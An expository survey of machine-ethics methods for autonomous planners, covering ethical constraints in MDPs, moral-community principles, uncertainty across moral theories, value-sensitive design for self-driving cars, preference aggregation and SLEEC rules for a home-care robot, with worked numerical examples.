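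The researchers also asked seven experts in planning and robotics, with no background in ethics, to program a car in two ways. The car was allowed an average of at most one minor violation per trip, either speeding when there were few pedestrians or driving at the limit when there were many. It was never allowed to speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. When the experts defined duties and a tolerance, every resulting policy met these requirements and was as fast as they allowed. Most of the policies made by editing the reward broke the requirements or were slower than necessary. The experts took 24 minutes on average with duties and 45 with rewards.

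The task favoured the duties version because its requirement, "at most one violation on average", was already stated as a tolerance. The taxi example shows why a reward can miss such a target. If each penalty point counts as less than 1⅓ minutes, the taxi always takes the fast route; if more, it always takes the slow one. No weight makes taking the fast route on one trip in three the single best plan. An ordinary constrained MDP, with a cost and a budget but no mention of duties, would have solved this problem equally well, but the study did not include one. The experts were also given the moral requirements, so the study does not show that the method helps anyone decide what those requirements should be.

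### Whose interests count

The taxi takes schoolchildren into account only because someone wrote a penalty for crowds. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, examine the choice of whose interests count in a decision. The people, animals or things whose interests count form the moral community, which a list of duties defines only implicitly. For example, a duty to stay in lane protects passengers and other motorists but may overlook cyclists and construction workers.

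Nashed and colleagues instead give the planner an explicit model of each member, containing the situations that member could be in and how good each one is for them. They call a system inclusive if it models the whole community, selective if it models part of it and exclusive if it models nobody. Their paper adds three moral principles that use such models:

- Under act utilitarianism, the robot must choose an action whose total expected value for the community is within τ of the highest possible total.
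- Under the Golden Rule, the robot must not lower any member's expected value by more than τ.
- Under the veil of ignorance, designers choose facts to ignore, such as which lane a car is in. The robot's value may then differ by at most τ from that of any member whose situation is otherwise the same.

The researchers tried these principles on cars merging from two lanes into one. A car with right of way can let another car in or drive on, and each car loses a point for every time step until it merges. The table shows the behaviour each tolerance led to, leaving out randomised policies for the veil of ignorance.

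| Principle | No permitted policy | Always lets others in | Sometimes lets others in | Always drives on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | – | Below 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | 3.80 or more |
| Golden Rule | – | – | Below 0.48 | 0.48 or more |
| Golden Rule, with a risk of accidents | Below 0.50 | – | – | 0.50 or more |
| Veil of ignorance over lanes | Below 1.69 | – | – | 1.69 or more |

With a tolerance of 1, the utilitarian car always lets others in, the Golden Rule car never does, and the veil of ignorance leaves the car without a policy. The tolerances are not directly comparable, since the utilitarian one applies to a total for several drivers and the Golden Rule one to each driver separately. Even a small change in one tolerance can change the result. When there is a risk of accidents, a car with a Golden Rule tolerance of 0.49 has no acceptable policy, while one with a tolerance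 of 0.50 always drives on. Nashed and colleagues think it is useful for a planner to be able to fail to find a policy, because the failure makes developers ask whether they should automate the task at all.

The explicit models still contain assumptions about what people want. In the experiment, every driver had the same goal as the robot car, to merge soon, so someone rushing to hospital counted the same as someone out for a drive. Nashed and colleagues say that developers need to meet stakeholders to find out who belongs to the community and what matters to its members. They reject crowdsourced answers as too general for a particular application, including those from the Moral Machine, an online survey about car accidents.

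### Several theories judging one plan

Svegliato and colleagues suggest that stakeholders with different moral views could require a policy to pass several tests. But the more tests there are, the more likely it is that no policy passes them all. The planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for the policy that is least objectionable under the different moral theories, so it finds an answer even in a dilemma.

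The planner uses hypothetical retrospection, a procedure devised by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which people imagine looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. In the planner's version, an outcome is objectionable under a moral theory only if another policy led to a better outcome and also had better prospects at the start. For example, a company might choose between developing a beauty product and researching a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it researches the drug and fails, it has nothing to regret because the risk was reasonable, but if it chooses the beauty product, it has reason to regret giving up the chance to save lives.

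The paper's main case is a well-known dilemma about stolen insulin. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, and his neighbour Carla has some. In a simple version, Hal's next delivery arrives in two hours. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, so his chance of surviving is 0.4² = 16%. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. If each death counts as −10 points, the expected value is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting.

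A utilitarian would therefore object if Hal waited and died, while someone who believes that theft is always wrong would object to stealing whatever the outcome. The people who approve the system can rank the theories, and a higher-ranked theory overrides objections from those below it. Otherwise, the planner multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of objections to it, adds the results, and picks the policy with the lowest score.

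Kolker and colleagues then ran a more detailed version, in which the delivery was 200 minutes away and Hal could leave money for the insulin.

| Theories and their ranking | Hal's choice | Objection score |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare equal | Steals | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steals | 0 |
| Carla's welfare first | Waits | 0 |
| Both equal, plus a ban on theft of equal rank | Steals | 0.237 |
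| Hal's welfare and a ban on theft without compensation first, Carla's welfare second | Steals and leaves as much money as possible | 0.147 |

A score of 0 does not mean that everyone would be satisfied. When Hal's welfare comes first, the ranking blocks the objections made on Carla's behalf. The last two rows are also hard to compare because Carla's welfare ranks lower in the last one.

Kolker and colleagues write that stealing matches intuition when the two people rank equally, since Hal's life is at greater risk. This seems doubtful given their own figures. In every 10 minutes, Hal has a 60% chance of dying, so he will almost certainly die if he waits. But Carla has a 10% chance once her insulin is gone, which comes to about 85% over three hours (1 − 0.9¹⁸). A theft that saved Hal would probably kill Carla, and many people would not find that intuitive.

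Kolker and colleagues exclude randomised policies, partly because they think randomness may be unacceptable in ethical decisions. Their planner would never, for example, randomly send the taxi past the schools on one trip in three. The planner solved the insulin problem in less than a tenth of a second, but that problem had only 286 combinations of state and time. The time and memory it needs could grow exponentially, so the researchers recommend it for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny.

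### Does the formula capture the theory?

The driving results suggest that the theories' names matter less than they seem to. The car meant to follow virtue ethics, which imitated cautious exemplars, had the same prices to two decimal places as the car meant to follow divine command theory with the longer list of forbidden states. The two cars probably drove identically, because the cautious exemplars drove at the speed limit among few pedestrians and below it among many, which is also the fastest driving that the forbidden states allow.

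Svegliato and colleagues describe their versions of moral theories as simplified approximations. Each formula leaves out something central to its theory. Divine command theory, for example, is mainly about where moral authority comes from, but the list of forbidden states that represents it could come from a god, a traffic law or an insurance company. The list also rules out any action with even a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching a forbidden state.

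The formula for duties departs from Ross in a more practical way. For Ross, only a stronger obligation can justify neglecting a duty, but in the simulation with a tolerance of 9, the car sometimes sped along the first road just because speeding saved time and it had penalty points to spare. The computer scientist Michael Anderson, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and a colleague came closer to Ross in 2006 with MedEthEx, a program that learned from experts' judgements when one medical duty outweighs another. According to Sharkey (2017) in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, the program arrived at the rule that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the refusal is not fully autonomous and either involves any harm or badly damages the patient's welfare.

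Copying exemplars leaves out their reasons. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (2026) argues that matching behaviour is not enough, because a virtuous person acts for the right reasons. "Phronesis" is Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, which includes knowing what to do in new situations. Practical wisdom would be most useful in states that no exemplar encountered, but the planner has no permitted action in those states.

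The later principles have similar problems. In the merging experiment, the moral community consisted of the other vehicles, so the "utilitarian" total left out the people in the robot car, whom a utilitarian would count equally. The formula for Rawls's veil of ignorance limits every inequality above the tolerance, even one that his maximin principle would allow. The insulin planner can recommend theft even though one of its theories forbids theft absolutely, because the planner weighs that theory's objections against those of the other theories.

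These mismatches would matter less if there were an independent way to check the behaviour. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) surveyed techniques from governors to model checking, which tests plans mathematically. He found no agreement on which theory suits which field or how to validate the result objectively. Many researchers test their programs on standard dilemmas, but a car that resolves one dilemma acceptably may still behave badly in ordinary traffic. It is safer to describe a limit by what it does, such as "no speeding near crowds", than by the theory that inspired it.

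### Ethical or merely restricted?

Svegliato and colleagues regard their systems as explicit ethical agents, a term the philosopher James Moor introduced in his classification of machines. Ethical impact agents are machines with morally important effects, and implicit ethical agents have good behaviour built in, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents represent ethical principles and use them to decide what to do. In Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor describes them as acting "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". Full ethical agents, such as adult humans, also have consciousness, intentions and free will.

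The planner partly fits this description, because its principle is written down separately and people can inspect it. But it handles a duty the same way as any other limit. If engineers replaced the penalty points with litres of fuel, the same program would plan a trip within a fuel limit. It is therefore more accurate to call the taxi "restricted" than "ethical".

Some philosophers would disagree. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* cites Beavers, who considers a moral agent to be any agent that "does the right thing morally, however determined". On this view, the taxi would count as moral if the slow route really were the right one. *Moral zombies* considers a similar objection, that a machine is a moral agent if it responds to reasons and criticism as people do, and replies that engineers may never build a machine that fully matches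 people in this. The taxi does not match them, since someone has to change its penalty for crowds if parents complain about it.

### The dispute over artificial moral agents

Researchers also disagree about whether to build moral reasoning into machines at all. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), Aimee van Wynsberghe, who developed care-centred VSD, and Robbins examined the arguments for building robots that reason about moral questions without real-time human input, and found none convincing.

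One such argument is that robots will inevitably need this ability as they enter hospitals and care homes. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in a morally important place without having a moral role. For example, a therapy dog needs training but not ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, advises a human operator, who makes the decision.

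Another argument is that moral reasoning would stop robots from harming people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that engineers already prevent harm with guards on lawnmowers and sensors in lift doors, or by keeping dangerous machines away from places such as nurseries. Ethics also covers rights, freedoms and ideas of a good life, so a machine that only avoids injuries should be called a safe robot. They add that nobody can show that a machine reasons about morality better than people do without first knowing the moral truth, and that people who hand over moral decisions may lose the ability to make them. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly can reason ethically.

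*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects replies from eight authors, whose views differ considerably. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson agree that ethics is more than preventing harm, and argue that robots need ethics for this reason. A robot looking after a child might rightly push the child over to keep them from running in front of a car. The Andersons would still leave ethically disputed decisions to people and hold designers responsible for what a machine does. Adam Poulsen would put safety first and allow only moral choices that are safe. For example, a robotic wheelchair could let an impatient user steer, but would take back control before a collision.

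Fabio Fossa's reply is the most relevant to planning. Fossa argues that if a task involves moral judgement when a person does it, engineers who fully automate it must either build in some substitute for that judgement or ignore the moral side of the task. Corti is not a counterexample, because a person still completes the task. Alan Winfield, by contrast, agreed with the critics that such robots are not inevitable, but thought it premature to call for a halt to commercial development because only a few laboratory prototypes existed in 2019.

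The merging experiment supports Fossa. Without a moral principle, the car never let anyone in. The choice is mostly about who has to wait, which a guard or a sensor cannot settle. The car's makers decide how it treats other drivers even if they never discuss the matter. But the experiment does not show that the car itself has to reason about morality, since people can choose the limit and the car can follow it.

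Formosa and Ryan (2020), in *Making Moral Machines*, require less of a moral agent. They argue that a machine can represent ethics explicitly in one limited area without being conscious. Their example is a car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and steers towards the smaller number to maximise happiness. They think engineers could probably build a simple version now, but treat whether anyone should as a separate question. They also argue that moral disagreement does not rule out such machines, because people agree on a good deal, including much of medical ethics and the laws of war. They would ask which kinds of artificial moral agent suit which settings and purposes, rather than accept or reject them all.

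Sharkey is more cautious. She discusses an experiment in which Winfield and colleagues programmed a robot to stop other robots, standing in for people, from falling into a hole. When two were in danger, the robot sometimes dithered between them. It had no rule for which to rescue first, although its hesitation looked like a moral struggle. In later work, Vanderelst and Winfield made a helpful robot competitive or deceptive just by changing its programming. Sharkey sees some value in continuing this research, but thinks it more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence.

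That advice is sensible where a decision depends on knowing the person. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine an older man at home who asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine. A designer could add a penalty for fetching it, but would then be imposing a view about drinking on someone they have never met. A caregiver could talk to the man and reconsider. With the taxi, no caregiver is available at each junction and every route has some effect on other people, so it makes sense to set limits in advance, provided that people can find out what they are. Svegliato and colleagues propose that the owner's manual list a car's moral requirements and their gaps, for example that the car takes account of pedestrians but not wildlife. The people on the pavement outside the schools will never see that manual, so the company would have to publish the list for them as well.

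## Weighing values that conflict

A moral limit gives one value complete priority over a robot's task. In everyday traffic, several values are often at stake, and none should always take priority. VSD researchers use the term "moral overload" for cases where values people prize conflict once engineers turn them into technical requirements. Umbrello and Yampolskiy, in *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability*, give safety and efficacy in self-driving cars as an example. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) list value tensions among eight grand challenges for the method.

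The engineer Sarah Thornton studied such conflicts in her doctoral thesis at Stanford University, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018). The thesis starts from the values of safety, legality and mobility, and uses VSD to develop software that controlled a real car on a closed course.

### Crossing a double yellow line

Suppose a stopped van blocks a self-driving car's lane. The oncoming lane is empty, but crossing the double yellow line to use it is illegal. Many human drivers would cross anyway.

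Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, express such choices mathematically by matching three kinds of ethical theory to three parts of a controller. Duties become constraints, because a duty holds regardless of the consequences. Consequences become costs, which the controller can trade against each other, and virtues become the weights on those costs. For example, an automated taxi might give its passengers' comfort a high weight, as a good chauffeur would, and an ambulance might keep further away from pedestrians.

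A basic steering controller minimises

J = C₁ Σᵢ eᵢ² + C₂ Σⱼ |δⱼ₊₁ − δⱼ|

where eᵢ is the car's distance from its intended path at point i, and δⱼ is the steering angle at step j. With a large C₂, the car steers gently but drifts further from the path. Engineers can add a cost for crossing the yellow line to this sum, or they can rule out every path that crosses it.

If the designers rule out crossing, the car waits until the van leaves, even if the van has broken down. The price of morality, meaning the performance lost by following an ethical rule, then has no upper limit. If the penalty is 10 points for crossing and 1 point for each minute of waiting, the car crosses once it expects to wait more than another 10 minutes.

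That rule assumes the car decides only once. Suppose the van has an 80% chance of leaving after 3 minutes and a 20% chance of staying for an hour. The expected wait is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 60 = 14.4 minutes, so the car would cross immediately and lose 10 points. If it instead waited 3 minutes and crossed only if the van was still there, it would lose 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 points on average and break the law one time in five.

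In Gerdes and Thornton's simulations, when both edges of the lane were hard constraints or carried a very high penalty for crossing, the car stopped behind the obstacle and stayed there, adding to the obstruction for the traffic behind it. When the penalty for crossing the centre line was low, as in a passing zone, the car passed the obstacle on the left. If the oncoming lane was too dangerous, it could use the shoulder. Thornton's thesis reports experiments with a real car on an obstructed road with a double yellow line.

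Engineers often compromise by using a soft constraint, which holds as long as the car can satisfy all its constraints and becomes a large penalty when it cannot. This helps if the car must either cross the line or hit something, but not when it is behind the van, because stopping there satisfies every constraint. The car will move on only if the penalty for crossing is small enough for the lost time to outweigh it.

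Gerdes and Thornton therefore recommend constraints to prevent collisions and penalties for breaking traffic laws. Their car must avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then other objects. They prefer these simple rules to a penalty based on expected injuries, which can have perverse results. In an example they take from Goodall, a car hits a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without because the first is more likely to survive, and this would discourage people from wearing helmets.

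People already weigh traffic laws against other aims. Google's self-driving cars initially had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other cars to stop, and human drivers often rolled through. Still, Gerdes and Thornton admit that a car programmed to bend the law is unsettling. A manufacturer that sets the penalty for crossing a yellow line at 10 makes a decision for its whole fleet that a driver would make for only one car.

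Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) reports a Stanford researcher's view that automated vehicles should follow the existing social contract around driving. That contract could explain why crossing the line is sometimes acceptable, but people who accept it might still disagree about whether to wait 2 minutes or 10 before crossing.

### A pedestrian hidden by a parked vehicle

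Safety and mobility conflict more sharply when something blocks the car's view. *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018), an early report that does not mention VSD, considers a large parked vehicle that may hide a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The car has to steer around the vehicle and choose a safe speed.

Thornton modelled the choice of speed as a POMDP. The state consists of the car's speed, its position along a 60-metre path and whether a pedestrian is crossing. At each step, the car can drive at 0% to 100% of its desired speed, in increments of 10%. It observes how much of the road ahead is hidden from its laser scanner and whether a detector reports a pedestrian.

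| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the end of the path | +100 |
| Not yielding to a pedestrian | −50 |
| Driving faster than 6 metres per second without seeing whether anyone is crossing | −5 |

In simulation, Thornton compared this planner with a simple rule that slows the car down when more of the road is hidden. With a pedestrian behind the parked vehicle, the simple rule slowed the car at first, then let it speed up and narrowly miss the person. The POMDP car slowed to about 2 metres per second and got stuck behind the parked vehicle. When the pedestrian was in plain view, the simple rule worked well, while the POMDP car barely got round the vehicle before it stopped at the crosswalk.

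The weights were only part of the problem, so lowering the penalty of 50 would not fully solve it. The steering software searched a shorter distance ahead when the car drove slowly, so at 2 metres per second it could no longer find a path round the vehicle. The planner also got little information from its sensors, because when nobody was crossing, its model treated every observation, including a report of a pedestrian, as equally likely. The model also left out the better view a car gets by edging forward, as a human driver would do in this situation.

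The penalty is also harder to interpret than it looks. Thornton describes a planner that penalises any movement while someone is crossing, apparently even if the car is still far away. If the car made two decisions a second, three seconds of slow driving would add up to a penalty of 300 points, three times the reward for finishing. A pedestrian who approved of a penalty of 50 against a reward of 100 would have approved a very different trade-off from the one the car makes.

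### Adding values to the reward

Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, applied a modified form of VSD to an occluded crosswalk. Their paper presents a first iteration, and Thornton's thesis presents two. Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues (2019), in *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections*, describe the reward in the thesis as a sum of four terms:

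r = g(legality) + g(safety) + g(efficiency) + g(smoothness)

The legality and safety terms encourage the car to stop when a pedestrian is in the crosswalk. The efficiency term rewards speed when the crosswalk is empty, and the smoothness term discourages abrupt changes in acceleration.

This version also differs from the early report in that the car controls its acceleration instead of choosing a percentage of its desired speed. The state now includes the car's previous acceleration, which the planner needs to calculate how abrupt a change is. It also includes whether the pedestrian is distracted, walking or standing still.

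Thornton and colleagues justify their choice of values by arguing that drivers already balance safety, legality and mobility, and that the public will probably judge self-driving cars by similar values. The abstracts of the paper and the thesis mention tests on a real car but no interviews or surveys. Graubohm, Schräder and Maurer (2020) began similarly with a driverless family car in *Value Sensitive Design in the Development of Driverless Vehicles*. The design team listed the stakeholders itself, though the paper calls for outside consultation before such a car goes on sale.

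Pedestrians might have asked for a different reward. The efficiency term concerns the car's speed, and none of the four terms measures how long a person waits at the kerb. Millar, Thornton and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that pedestrians value mobility too.

### Priorities instead of weights

Kapania and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with fixed priorities. They named the car's occupants, pedestrians and other traffic as stakeholders, and ranked avoiding collisions above comfort and traffic flow.

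When a pedestrian starts to cross, the simulated car drives on if it will pass well before the person reaches its lane. Otherwise, it checks whether it can stop. Braking at a rate a from a speed v takes a distance of v² ÷ 2a. At the simulated speed of 4.5 metres per second, this is about 5.1 metres for comfortable braking and 1.1 metres for the hardest possible braking. The car brakes comfortably if it has room, brakes harder if it does not, and speeds up to clear the crosswalk if it cannot stop in time.

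In 1,500 simulated crossings, half with each method, both cars kept a safe distance from the pedestrian. Thornton's planner could brake more gently, but it also slowed down for people who were waiting for the car to pass. The comparison put her planner at a disadvantage because Kapania and colleagues fixed the pedestrian's posture as "stopped", which removed information the planner was designed to use.

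Kapania and colleagues also tested their controller on a real car, with a simulated pedestrian. In the hardest of six runs, the car overshot its stopping point by nearly 2.5 metres, which was safe only because they had placed that point 5 metres before the crosswalk.

Fixed priorities contain value judgements too. One requirement is that the car should not yield until somebody begins to cross, so a bold pedestrian can make it stop, while a cautious one who waits for a large gap has no effect on it. Kapania and colleagues cite research showing that the gap people accept depends partly on their age. If older people need longer gaps, some of the car's efficiency may come from making them wait longer.

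### Limiting when the car may choose

Another way to limit the harm from a bad weighting is to restrict the situations in which the car may use it. Engineers already define an operational design domain for automated vehicles, the conditions in which the vehicle can operate safely. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, propose value-aligned operational design domains. Each one includes a ranking of the goals that the car may sacrifice for one another, and conditions for entering, staying in and leaving the domain. When the car leaves, control passes to another domain or to an outside authority, such as the driver.

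In their example, a car on a highway may trade off emissions, travel time and smooth traffic. It can start making these trade-offs only if it does not plan to leave the highway within 60 seconds. The driver has accepted a journey up to 20% longer, and if the car predicts with 85% confidence that it will exceed this limit, it asks the driver what to do. On a 50-minute journey, the car could therefore add up to 10 minutes to reduce emissions or help other traffic without asking the driver.

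A similar domain could let the car wait behind the stopped van for ten minutes and then require it to ask a remote operator, who would be responsible for the decision to break the law. Asking the operator helps little if they are approving hundreds of requests an hour and have no time to look at the road.

The ranking also gives the car no way to choose between lower emissions and a faster trip in the highway example, because all three goals have the same rank. Rakow and colleagues leave open how often a car may disregard a value before it counts as misaligned. They suggest, for instance, that the car could put the environment before driving efficiency for more than half of the distance. A car could meet that target by saving fuel where this is easy and ignoring emissions everywhere else.

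The proposal is an untested concept, and its most useful part may be its method for finding conflicts. Designers model the goals, beliefs and possible actions of the car and the people around it, search for situations where these goals conflict, and discuss them with stakeholders. A cyclist who dislikes a legal overtake might mention splashing water or noise, which the designers had left out of the model. The designers could then improve the car's sensors, forbid close overtaking or relax the target for travel time.

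Rakow and colleagues also separate actual conflicts from those that exist only because someone has a false or incomplete picture of the situation. If nobody is behind the vehicle parked at Thornton's crosswalk, safety and mobility do not conflict, and a better view would show this.

### Scoring plans by people's reasons

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, study a problem much like the double yellow line. In the incident that inspired their work, a Tesla driving itself stayed behind a slow cyclist on a road where overtaking was illegal. They compared four plans: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. Each plan T receives the score

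S(T) = B(w) × Σᵢ wᵢ Sᵢ(T)

where Sᵢ(T) measures from 0 to 1 how well the plan fits person i's reasons, and wᵢ is that person's weight. The people are a policymaker who wants cars to obey lane rules, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants safety and comfort. The factor B(w) is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone. It equals 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when someone has no weight.

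With equal weights, the overtake with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could change which option scores highest, which Suryana and colleagues see as a reason to be open about the weights. They suggest that a regulator could also infer the weights that would explain a car's behaviour by observing it.

The closest overtake won even though the cyclist had a third of the weight. The formulas for people's reasons, which the researchers chose themselves, help to explain why equal weights do not make people's concerns count equally. When the car is d metres over the line, the policymaker's score at that moment is e^(−0.2d). The driver's score falls in the same way with each second that the car follows the cyclist beyond a tolerated time. A car 3.5 metres over the line, the width of a whole lane, therefore still scores 0.50, as does a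 car that has followed for 3.5 seconds too long. Passing the cyclist one metre too close lowers the safety part of the cyclist's score only to 0.82.

The factor B(w) cannot protect the cyclist either. It depends on the weights but not on the plan, so it multiplies every plan's score by the same number without changing their order. If the driver has 98% of the weight and the others have 1% each, every score is very low, but the driver's favourite plan will almost certainly still win. Requiring the cyclist's own score to stay above some minimum would protect the cyclist better.

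In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) treat road users as having claims on the car. They offer several decision rules to suit different moral positions, so someone still has to choose which rule to use.

### Compromises that weights cannot find

Designers can put off choosing weights by showing people the Pareto front and letting them pick a plan. The front can include plans that no weighted sum would select.

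| Plan | Minutes lost | Seconds in the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the van to leave | 12 | 0 |
| Overtake immediately | 0 | 12 |
| Wait until the van moves closer to the kerb, then overtake | 7 | 7 |

If each column has a weight of one half, the first two plans have a weighted total of 6 and the compromise has a total of 7. Shifting weight to either column lowers the total of one of the extreme plans further, so the compromise never has the lowest total. But no other plan is better on both measures, and many people might prefer the compromise. If the car were instead constrained to lose at most 8 minutes, and minimized its time in the oncoming lane within that limit, it would choose the compromise.

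With six or seven values, however, a large share of the possible plans may be on the front, and the list could become too long to be useful. The car also can't consult people when it reaches the van, so they would have to choose beforehand for a whole class of situations, some of which will differ from the examples they saw.

### Averaging people's answers

Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* argues that makers of self-driving cars need to be open about the value trade-offs in their mathematical models. Reed Mobility's *Ethical Roads* (2023) discusses ethical goal functions, which describe society's expectations in mathematical form. Writing such a function requires combining the expectations of people who disagree.

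Averaging is the simplest method. Suppose five residents say a car should wait 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30 minutes before it crosses the double yellow line. The mean is 13.4 and the median, or middle answer, is 10. If designers use the mean, the resident who wants 30 minutes can get it by answering 113. A resident who insists on a total ban, which is an infinite wait, would make the mean infinite and so have a veto.

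The median stays at 10 in both cases. As long as everyone prefers results closer to their own ideal, nobody can gain from giving a false answer. But the median ignores how strongly people feel. A mother who wants a long wait because her children play by the road counts the same as a commuter who slightly prefers a short one.

Averaging preferences makes no sense for some choices. If half the residents want the car to pass the van on the left and half want it to pass on the right, the average path runs into the van.

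### Voting on a plan

Residents could instead vote on distinct plans. Suppose a passenger, a cyclist who uses the shoulder and a traffic officer each rank the car's three options.

| Choice | Passenger | Cyclist | Traffic officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pass on the left | Wait | Use the shoulder |
| Second | Use the shoulder | Pass on the left | Wait |
| Third | Wait | Use the shoulder | Pass on the left |

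Two of the three prefer passing on the left to using the shoulder, two prefer using the shoulder to waiting, and two prefer waiting to passing on the left, so whichever plan the car follows, a majority prefers another.

Changing the voting method does not remove the difficulty. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking can always give a consistent result and also meet three reasonable conditions. The conditions are that the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone in it does, that the group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and that no single person dictates the result.

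In the WeBuildAI project of 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues applied voting to a real service that delivers donated food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff helped build models of their own priorities, such as how they weighed need against travel distance. Each model ranked the possible recipients of a donation, and the Borda count combined these rankings by giving a recipient more points the higher a model ranked it. Participants felt that the models represented their beliefs, and the project improved the fairness of the process and the distribution of the food. It also exposed inconsistencies in how the service had been making decisions.

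The Borda count violates one of Arrow's conditions. Suppose three residents rank passing on the left first, waiting second and the shoulder third, while two rank waiting first, the shoulder second and passing third. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, waiting wins by 7 points to 6. If the designers leave the shoulder off the list, passing wins by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their mind. Whoever draws up the list of plans can therefore influence the result. Voters can also influence it by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that misreporting sometimes gets a voter a better result under any non-random voting method in which at least three options can win and no voter is a dictator.

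Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, so a designer can avoid it by asking how strongly people feel and adding up the answers, as Suryana and colleagues' score does. The economist John Harsanyi argued for such sums in 1955. If each person and the group as a whole choose consistently under risk, and the group respects unanimous preferences, then the group must act as if it maximised a weighted sum of people's utilities. But the proof does not supply the weights or a way to tell whether a cyclist's 0.5 is worth the same as a driver's.

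A cyclist voting alongside nine drivers who all agree will lose almost any vote. A town could therefore set the minimum distance between cars and cyclists beforehand, and have residents vote only on how long a car should wait behind a van.

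## Writing rules with stakeholders and checking them by software

Residents can discuss a rule that sets a minimum distance between cars and cyclists without knowing how a car's planning software works. A robot in a patient's home may need dozens of such rules, and people who each know part of the problem can easily write two that contradict each other. SLEEC rules, named for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express, are one way to deal with this. Lawyers, ethicists, users and engineers write them together in the form "when X happens, do Y, unless Z", and software checks them for contradictions.

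### From principle to rule

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method in five stages, using the example of a robot that helps people dress at home. The team first lists the principles that matter in that setting, such as autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm. These principles can come from laws, professional codes, religious customs or ethical theories.

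In the second stage, the team chooses a proxy, something concrete that stands for a principle, for each principle and matches it to something the robot can do. For example, following the user's instructions is a proxy for respecting autonomy, and the team matches it to the robot's ability to recognise speech. This gives a preliminary rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. In the third stage, the team asks which other principles the rule could harm. In the fourth, it looks for conflicts and adds exceptions, called defeaters. In the fifth, it checks the longer rule for new problems and returns to the third stage if it finds any.

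Townsend and colleagues do not expect the list of exceptions ever to be complete. They suggest stopping when further changes no longer make people more confident in the rule. They also accept that a set of privacy rules covers only some of what privacy means.

### A request to open the curtains

Suppose a patient asks the robot to open the curtains while she is undressed. A nurse concerned with autonomy and a lawyer concerned with privacy might have written these two rules:

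- Rule A: when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 2 minutes
- Rule B: when OpenCurtainRequest and underDressed then not OpenCurtain within 10 minutes

If she asks at 9:00, rule A requires the robot to open the curtains by 9:02, and rule B forbids opening them before 9:10. Each rule is reasonable, but the robot cannot obey both. Adding "unless underDressed" to rule A removes the contradiction.

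Townsend and colleagues fix their version the same way, and have the robot explain why the curtains are staying closed. They then notice that a refusal could badly upset the patient, so they add a second exception.

| | Patient is calm | Patient is highly distressed |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed | Opens the curtains | Opens the curtains |
| Undressed | Keeps them closed and explains | Opens the curtains |

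If the team added the second exception only to rule A, rule B would still forbid opening the curtains, and the two rules would conflict again whenever the patient was both undressed and distressed. The exception also requires the robot to recognise distress. Townsend and colleagues point out that emotion recognition may create a legal duty to tell the patient about it, so fixing one rule can require adding another.

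Software can find the clash, but people have to decide which exception to add. Townsend and colleagues have stakeholders judge which principle matters most in the situation instead of ranking the principles beforehand. If people cannot agree, the team has to decide how to proceed. The paper is a proof of concept and describes no consultation with patients, so it is unclear whether patients would choose these exceptions.

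The patient arguably has the strongest claim to decide, because the rule protects her privacy. She may not mind being seen, or may live too high up for anyone to see in. A robot that told her she was undressed and asked whether to open the curtains anyway would respect both her privacy and her autonomy. Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, explore solutions like this, in which the person and the robot resolve a conflict together. Asking would work less well for a patient with advanced dementia, and a relative or caregiver might have to choose the rule for her.

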